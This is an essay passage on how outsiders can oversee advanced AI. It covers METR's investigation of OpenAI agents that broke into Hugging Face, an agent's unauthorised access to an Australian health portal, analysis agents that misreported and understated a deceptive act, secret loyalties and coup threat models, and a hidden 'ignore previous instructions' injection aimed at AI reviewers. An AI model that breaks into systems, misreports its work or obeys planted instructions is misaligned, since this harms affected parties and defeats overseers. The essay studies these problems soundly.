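A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Members need relevant expertise and must be independent of AI developers. The independence rule probably excludes many of the people who know most about the newest models, because they work for the companies that make them. It also gives members less reason to protect a developer. Members must keep confidential information secret, so a journalist who doubts one of their conclusions may be unable to check it.

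### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behavior. According to The Decoder, METR had been arguing that companies should log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

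METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

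OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI told METR that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

Other limits on METR's investigation were tighter. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, so METR did not examine a later break-in by agents at OpenAI itself. The company's inquiry and planned repairs were also outside its scope. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which METR could not question or test. OpenAI had shut this model down after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.

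OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some information about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR assures readers that, except where it noted otherwise, the missing material was not important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this without seeing the material, so the assurance is useful only to those who trust METR.

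The extra visits improved the investigation. METR's investigators were specialists, but because they had seen only part of the evidence, they at first thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a stage of a large project. On the third visit they learned that the name belonged to an agent. A fuller set of transcripts also let them trace nearly every message to the agent that had written it.

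METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. The investigators wrote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. Goldman's novice would count this influence as a sign of possible bias, even though no money changed hands.

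The result was still much better than an account from OpenAI alone. METR published unflattering facts about the agents and listed the weaknesses of its own work. It also called the exercise an excellent precedent. It may be one for letting researchers in early, but it is a much weaker precedent for independence, because OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the questions and the dates and made the final decision about what the public could read.

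### Checking AI with AI

The transcripts were too long for three people to read. If they had split 1,300 transcripts evenly and worked ten hours on each of the six days, they would have had about eight minutes for each. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model.

These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of the pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and no one noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly deceptive act so mildly that METR considered the description substantially misleading. When the investigators had another agent review the same act, it replied that the first description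 might have been too harsh.

METR found no clear case of the model lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one. In the terms of the debate experiments, the investigators were relying on a single consultant with no opponent. A model from another company might have made different mistakes, and comparing the two could have exposed some of them.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude leads, and it uses its own models to make the ratings. The ratings may be accurate, and no person could easily read that much work. But if the models tend to overrate work like their own, the index will be too high, and outsiders would need the underlying records to check.

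### Who chooses the auditors

Private evaluators are likely to become more important. In a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to police themselves and to have outside auditors examine their controls. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to AP. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

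An evaluator who works inside the company can see more than one who visits for six days, and can ask what a strange result means while the people who ran the test still remember it. But he may come to like his colleagues and their project, as Harry Collins did after years among physicists. AP notes that the companies can stop using evaluators or limit what they see. An embedded evaluator would be much harder to ignore if no one but a third party could end his appointment.

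Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked AP what government testing was for if companies were also hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a government could check those evaluators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for British testing firms in sensitive fields such as critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. The companies being tested would then have less say over who counts as qualified.

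The proposal would also have AISI help British firms win business in what its supporters hope will be a very large market. That would give AISI a double role like the Atomic Energy Commission's, though promoting testing firms is less dangerous than promoting reactor builders. Still, an institute that has helped a testing firm grow may be slow to say that the firm's tests are poor.

The bodies compare as follows:

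| Body | Who gets in | What they see | Who can verify their findings | Who can remove or stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mostly technical staff hired by the government | New models, if developers agree | Other evaluators, if they have the same model | Ministers, and developers who withhold models |
| CAISSI | Government staff and political appointees | What companies agree to share | Hardly anyone outside government while it publishes nothing | The administration |
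| EU scientific panel | Experts independent of AI developers | What the AI Office gives them, some of it obtained by legal order | Few outsiders, because much of the evidence is confidential | The European Commission |
| METR at OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI invited | Transcripts and messages from dates OpenAI chose | OpenAI, which has the full records | OpenAI, by not inviting them back |

Someone can dismiss the experts at each of these bodies, so the replacement barrier hardly appears. In three of the four cases, the companies under scrutiny can end or narrow the work by refusing to cooperate.

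### A small pool of experts

Governments compete with AI companies for technical specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. But Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

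Computing is also expensive. The $400,000 of free model use in METR's investigation equals 4 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget. If the centre had to pay that much for each investigation, 25 of them would use up a year's budget and leave nothing for staff.

Many evaluators learned the subject at the companies they now examine. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined AISI. Former employees know where a company is likely to have cut corners, and Barnes and Irving have both spoken openly about the risks of AI. But evaluators recruited from a few companies may share those companies' blind spots. By Goldman's argument about independence, their agreement would then be weaker evidence that they are right.

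Shared tools could have a similar effect. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to become the industry standard because it would lower costs for new firms. They are probably right that it would let more people into the field. But evaluators who run the same flawed test will all get the same wrong answer.

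People who have recently left AI companies can also act as counter-experts. The New York City Council heard from some at a hearing on AI risk in October 2026. They know things legislators could not find in published papers, and they no longer need their old employer's approval, although confidentiality agreements or shares in the company may still make them careful. Their information goes out of date quickly, so legislators who rely on them will always need more people to leave.

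### The breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health data portal. Australian officials disclosed this on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports a speech in which Narayan, the British AI minister, noted that the Australian government said no personal medical records were known to have been accessed.

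For about three months, the public knew nothing about one of the first known cases of an AI agent breaking into a government system by itself. Anyone can understand that an agent got into files it had no permission to see. Australian legislators needed to be told about the break-in before they could ask who was responsible or whether it could happen again, but they didn't need to know how the model worked.

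An outside inspector could hardly have found the breach by testing the model beforehand, because it happened on a particular website during OpenAI's own work. The evidence was in the company's and the portal's records. AI overseers therefore need mandatory incident reports from companies as much as they need early access to models. The British government is looking at how people could identify and report "near misses", in which an AI system nearly causes harm. Airlines have reported near misses for decades, and these reports are valuable because accidents are too rare to learn much from.

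### What non-technical officials can do

Burnham's handling of AISI's advice shows how much a politician without technical training can do. In late November the institute's directors wrote to him about the growing risks, and AISI published their letter at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He quoted from it to a parliamentary committee the same day. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

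Burnham could understand this warning and act on it, but he could not check it himself. He announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research, but they have interests of their own. He had the letter published, which allowed other specialists to tell him if AISI was wrong. In Weber's account, a king who heard only from his own officials lacked that advantage.

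The warning was also about general trends. A minister will find it much harder to judge advice on whether a particular model is safe to release, and a public letter may leave out the relevant results because publishing them would help attackers.

### Access or understanding

For nearly everyone outside the companies, lack of access is currently a greater barrier than lack of technical expertise. AISI lost access to new models although its staff were able to test them. Congress could not read CAISI's findings because the centre had stopped publishing them, and Australians did not hear about the breach for months. In each case, handing over a model or publishing a document would have removed the obstacle without requiring legislators to learn computer science.

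The best argument that overseers need technical understanding is that even experts struggle once they have access. METR's investigators had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and could not read them without help from a model they did not fully trust. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to test AI agents, told AP that evaluators used to look only at an agent's final answer, such as whether it had booked the right flight. They can miss a serious mistake along the way unless they examine every step, and there is still no standard way to do this.

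Evaluators also run out of tests. AISI's specialists had expected to use one of their hardest cybersecurity tests for several months, and De Zoete said the institute had expected the whole series to last much longer. In late 2026 an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, without the safeguards of the public model, passed the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. Anybody can see from the result that the model is very capable, but a test that a model passes at the first attempt cannot show how much more it could do. AISI needed access to the model even to find out that the test was too easy.

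METR's difficulty was partly a lack of time, however, and OpenAI controlled how much time it had. Suppose that a careful person needs a full day to read one transcript. Three people would need 433 working days, nearly two years, to read all 1,300, but 30 people could do it in about nine weeks. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes its AI analysts made. If so, the transcripts were hard to check mainly because there were so many of them, and a government could have solved that by sending more people for longer.

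More readers would not have helped if the written reasoning had been misleading or too strange to follow. METR already found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, and it could not rule out that agents had altered some records without leaving a trace. The difficulty of understanding the records is therefore already a barrier for the few evaluators who get in. If companies opened their records, it would quickly become the main barrier for everyone else, because few outsiders could make sense of them and most people with the same expertise work for the companies.

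## Whether superintelligence would be harder for outsiders to oversee

METR's investigators struggled to interpret AI agents that fell well short of superintelligence. Everyone overseeing a superintelligence would have that trouble all the time. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission's head of reactor development could not explain the cooling standards he was defending, but other people in the nuclear programme could. A body overseeing a superintelligence might find nobody able to explain the system. Weber thought kings and parliaments were dilettantes facing experts. The body's members would be in the same position, and outsiders would have to judge their work.

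### The four barriers in the two cases

Reserving every seat on an oversight body for engineers may be harder to justify for a superintelligence than for a reactor. A reactor engineer can find mistakes in a cooling analysis that a lawyer would miss. A machine-learning engineer would know more than a lawyer about how developers train and test an AI system, but if neither could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, the engineer's advantage would be smaller than the reactor engineer's. Outsiders would still need security clearances, which would probably be stricter.

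Outsiders would have less access to evidence about a superintelligence than about a nuclear reactor. Reactors give off heat and radioactivity that people outside the fence can measure, and critics in the early 1970s made use of both. Most of the evidence of what an AI system has done is in its operator's records, so outsiders would depend more on the operator being willing, or legally required, to hand them over.

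The checking barrier changes most. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) gives three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm, such as one for credit scoring, reached its decision. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret, people may lack the technical training to read it, or the decision may be hard to follow because of how machine-learning systems work and the scale on which people use them. Secrecy is an access barrier, and study can make up for a lack of training, as Henry Kendall showed in the cooling dispute. But when the difficulty comes from the system itself, even trained people with all the files cannot check its decisions. Nuclear power also raised some questions that could not be answered, such as the effect of tiny doses of radiation, but physicists understood how a reactor worked.

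In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. The proof was public, and its readers included some of the best mathematicians in the world. One of them thought the paper could be useful after serious rewriting, so bad writing was part of the problem. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's reasoning outsiders could follow if it were explained better.

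Superintelligence could make overseers harder or easier to replace. It could do much of their technical work, which would make any particular human overseer easier to replace than a reactor physicist. The system itself might then become indispensable. Indispensability alone need not give it power, as Weber's example of slaves shows, but it might be much easier for copies of one AI system to act together than it was for Michels' party leaders.

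### Reasons to expect it to be harder

If no human could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, outsiders would have no human counter-expert like Kendall. People could still catch particular mistakes, but nobody independent could tell the public that they had understood the whole argument that the system was safe.

The overseers would therefore have to check the system with other AI systems, and outsiders would have to trust those too. Some mathematics already works this way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model found the arguments for ten new results and also put them into a form a computer could check.

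Another problem is that a superintelligence could produce work faster than people can check it. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the Navier-Stokes proof and another 17 to translate it into computer code and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, then showed that the code and the written proof do not match. They noticed this only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. In October 2026 OpenAI released another 722 mathematical manuscripts. A team that needed two weeks for each would take almost 28 years to check them all. Many are probably easier to check than the Navier-Stokes proof, but a superintelligence could produce far more than 722. Overseers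 could refuse to act on anything that people had not checked, but this would cause long delays.

The danger of superintelligence would also give overseers a good reason for secrecy. A thief who steals a reactor design still needs fuel and a factory, but one who copies an AI system needs only enough computers to run it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether overseers were keeping a secret for safety or for their own convenience, and experts sometimes withhold information from the public even when releasing it could not hurt anyone.

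On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang-Mills theory, the equations that describe three of the four fundamental forces. It gave the 1,147-page text to a committee of five physicists, who said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up to advise it on publishing results called for immediate release, as the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied with the computer-checked version and published it. They still withheld the written text, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

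The committee released the text later that month, after what it called "a good deal of controversy". It had felt obliged to check an important claim before distributing it. Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so withholding the text only prevented other people from challenging it. Woit is a harsh critic who calls the text "slop", but he is right about this. Journals also review papers in private, but they do not usually announce a paper's result before reviewing it.

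A superintelligence might need overseers indefinitely, whereas Weinberg's cadre had to last only as long as its sites were radioactive. New members would have to learn about the system from the members they replaced or from the system itself. If the system also advised on who was qualified to oversee it, it would have the influence over entry that Goldman attributes to the people who award credentials.

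In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry more about the people who control advanced AI. A few officials or executives might have exclusive access to systems with superhuman abilities. They might also give AI systems secret loyalties, so that the systems served them while appearing to serve the public. Exclusive access would make these loyalties harder to find, because outsiders would have to search with weaker tools than the insiders had used to hide them. Nuclear oversight had no close equivalent. Weinberg's guardians could have abused their position, but they would have needed other people's cooperation, and any of those people might have revealed the abuse.

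Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, argues that public decisions may lose their legitimacy when governments rely on algorithms to make them. This objection applies even if the system works well and everyone in charge is honest. It draws on the philosopher David Estlund's concern about epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. People could resist the algorithms or find ways to accommodate them, but Danaher doubts that either would succeed without risking other things they value. He fears that people will end up with little chance to take part in public decisions.

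Danaher's objection is weaker if the system answers only factual questions and elected representatives decide which risks to accept, as Dahl would have wanted. But nobody can be sure which parts of a recommendation are factual without being able to follow the reasoning behind it.

### AI advisers for outsiders

AI could also give outsiders the expertise they lack. An AI tutor could have explained Mark Harrington's list of medical terms to him in minutes and answered his questions until he understood the plan for an AIDS trial. A good tutor might teach a legislator as much as the human overseers know, and their greater knowledge is what lets them dismiss her objections now. But no tutor could teach her to follow reasoning that is beyond all humans.

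Other AI systems could also look for mistakes for her. Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra whether one step of the Navier-Stokes proof matched the code. It found a discrepancy in less than three and a half minutes, even though the work was OpenAI's own. But they had told it which step worried them, and as mathematicians they could judge its answer.

When Melissa Lee asked ChatGPT to check one of OpenAI's October results, the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), 24tv.ua's Russian-language account of her article. The verdict may have been right, or the model may have rejected the result simply because it involved an AI solving a famous problem. An outsider could not tell which from the verdict alone.

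People can also try to deceive an AI adviser directly. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes a published paper with text hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The text instructed any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a good review. An operator could hide a similar instruction in a safety report that it expects legislators to give their AI advisers.

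An outsider with an AI adviser is still a novice choosing which expert to believe, and experiments have found that AI can be as persuasive when it is wrong as when it is right. She is much less likely to be misled if the adviser can show her something she can check herself.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute, and the checker doesn't need to know whether the person who suggested 83 and 97 is honest or how he found them.

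Proof checkers do something similar for difficult mathematics. To use Lean, the best-known checker in these disputes, a mathematician writes the theorem in a formal language. A person or an AI writes the proof in the same language, and a program tests each step against fixed rules of logic. The reader still has to make sure that the author has not added assumptions or used the command "sorry", which allows gaps in the proof. Anyone can run the check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics.

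OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of 6 October 2026, which covered 372 groups of related results, are the largest test so far. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean. For the other 58 per cent, readers had to rely on experts or AI reviewers. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

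Even specialists can accept a result before they understand it if the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof that picks up where his own paper left off. He presumes the proof is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version, though he calls the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque". An outsider could check the proof in Lean and have as much reason as Yuen to believe the theorem, provided that she understands its statement correctly.

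### What the checker leaves out

A checker confirms that a proof is valid. It cannot confirm that the theorem says what people wanted to know.

Suppose engineers want a proof that a reactor will never get hotter than 400 degrees. They define the safety margin as 400 minus the temperature and ask an AI to prove that the margin is never negative. If they write this with Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, Lean rounds negative answers up to zero, so 400 − 900 equals 0. The theorem is then true at every temperature, and Lean will accept the proof even if the reactor can get hot enough to melt.

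Someone who knew Lean would spot this quickly and would need to read only the statement and its definitions, which may take up a page when the proof fills thousands. This makes the barrier to checking much lower, but disputes about a statement can still be hard to settle.

The Lean version of the Yang-Mills proof is about a million lines long, and the five physicists concentrated on whether it matched the official problem. They decided that it solved the first half. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objects that the official description doesn't accept "weak-existence (compactness)" without further results, and he thinks the code proves only weak existence. Arthur Jaffe, a member of the committee, co-wrote the official description, which is a reason to take the committee's judgement seriously. An outsider would have to learn some quantum field theory to decide between Woit and the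 committee, but she wouldn't have to read the code.

Woit also reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. AI helped outsiders in this case, but only after the committee had released the code.

A checked proof can also differ from the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that passed the check. The theorem was true, but anyone who took the passing check as approval of the original argument would have been wrong.

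The mismatch between paper and code in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof is more technical. The paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, or rates of change, while the code proves only a weaker estimate that needs five. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician may find this a nuisance, but an overseer who approved a system because of its written safety argument could be relying on a part that nobody had checked.

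Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They show that the task is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no computer can solve in every case. This result limits only general methods, so people can still check a particular translation, as these three did.

A checker cannot verify many claims about an AI system. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced nearly every October manuscript from a single prompt, but it released neither the prompts nor the model. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can reproduce them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Whether a superintelligence will obey its overseers next year is also a question about behaviour. To prove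 an answer, someone would first have to describe the system and its surroundings mathematically, and an accurate enough description might be as hard to understand as the system.

### Why independence matters more than number

Outsiders might do better with several AI advisers, but advisers that share a flaw can fail together. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on that one.

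Suppose an outsider asks three advisers whether a system is safe and goes with the majority. Each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that makes all three wrong together. The majority is then wrong

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077,

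or about 7.7 per cent of the time. Adding advisers with the same flaw helps only a little:

| Advisers | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Eleven advisers who might share the flaw are more likely to give a wrong majority than three who do not. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the flaw also makes each adviser less accurate. If each adviser were still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, and the shared flaw caused half of those errors, three advisers would give a wrong majority about 5.8 per cent of the time, about twice the figure for three independent advisers.

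She could be more cautious and act only when all three said the system was safe. If it were unsafe, three independent advisers would all miss this 0.1 per cent of the time, but three advisers with the shared flaw would all miss it 5.1 per cent of the time.

An outsider therefore gains more from one adviser with different weaknesses than from ten more of the same kind. Such an adviser may be hard to find, because companies train their models on much of the same text and may copy one another's methods, so models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would help if the providers' models had different weaknesses.

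Rival companies would at least have a reason to expose each other's failures. But a rival would need a system capable enough to find them, and the first superintelligence might have no equal. Two systems might also share a bias, such as a preference for less supervision, and in Krishna and Morgan's model the decision-maker gains nothing by consulting a second expert with the same bias.

### Watching the people in charge

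Outsiders need much less technical knowledge to judge the human overseers than to judge the system. They can ask whether an official used the system to help her brother's company, or whether the overseers published a report when the law required it. An auditor who doesn't know how to trade bonds can still catch a bank manager who steals. People didn't have to understand Yang-Mills theory to see that five physicists were withholding a text, and the physicists released it because enough people complained.

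This works for abuses that leave a trace. A secret loyalty might leave none until someone used it, so Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties. These audits take technical skill and access to the system, and outsiders would then have to trust the auditors. The overseers could also defend a suspicious decision by claiming that the system had recommended it for reasons too complicated to explain.

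The law could forbid overseers to act on such reasons, for example by requiring an explanation that a court could assess before they used the system against anyone. The overseers would sometimes have to reject good advice, and a dishonest official could invent a plausible explanation. But if a court caught the official lying, it could remove him without understanding the system.

### Whether the system is aligned

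An AI system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what the people it serves want. A superintelligence that was perfectly loyal to its overseers would help them hide their abuses from outsiders, so outsiders benefit from alignment only if the system also serves the public and obeys the law.

An aligned superintelligence might be easier for outsiders to oversee than nuclear power was. It could answer a legislator's questions as fully as the committee's, explain its conclusions as far as people could follow them, report an official who misused it, and do the overseers' technical work. But overseers could not assume that the system was aligned, because that would be one of the main things they had to find out, and its own assurance would be very weak evidence.

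If the system were misaligned or loyal only to a few people, its oversight would probably be harder for outsiders to check than nuclear oversight ever was. Some of their defences would still work. For example, they could trust a machine-checked proof of a correctly stated theorem, whoever supplied it, as long as the proof checker ran on a computer the system could not tamper with and had no bug the system could exploit. But the system could still choose to prove true theorems that gave a misleading impression.

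Independent advisers would be even more valuable, because copies of an untrustworthy system might all give the same wrong answer when that served their goals. Outsiders could still dismiss officials who broke the rules, which would protect them from the officials but not from the system. Outsiders could also look for evidence that the system had not produced, such as the Australian health portal's own records, and compare it with what the system and its operator told them.
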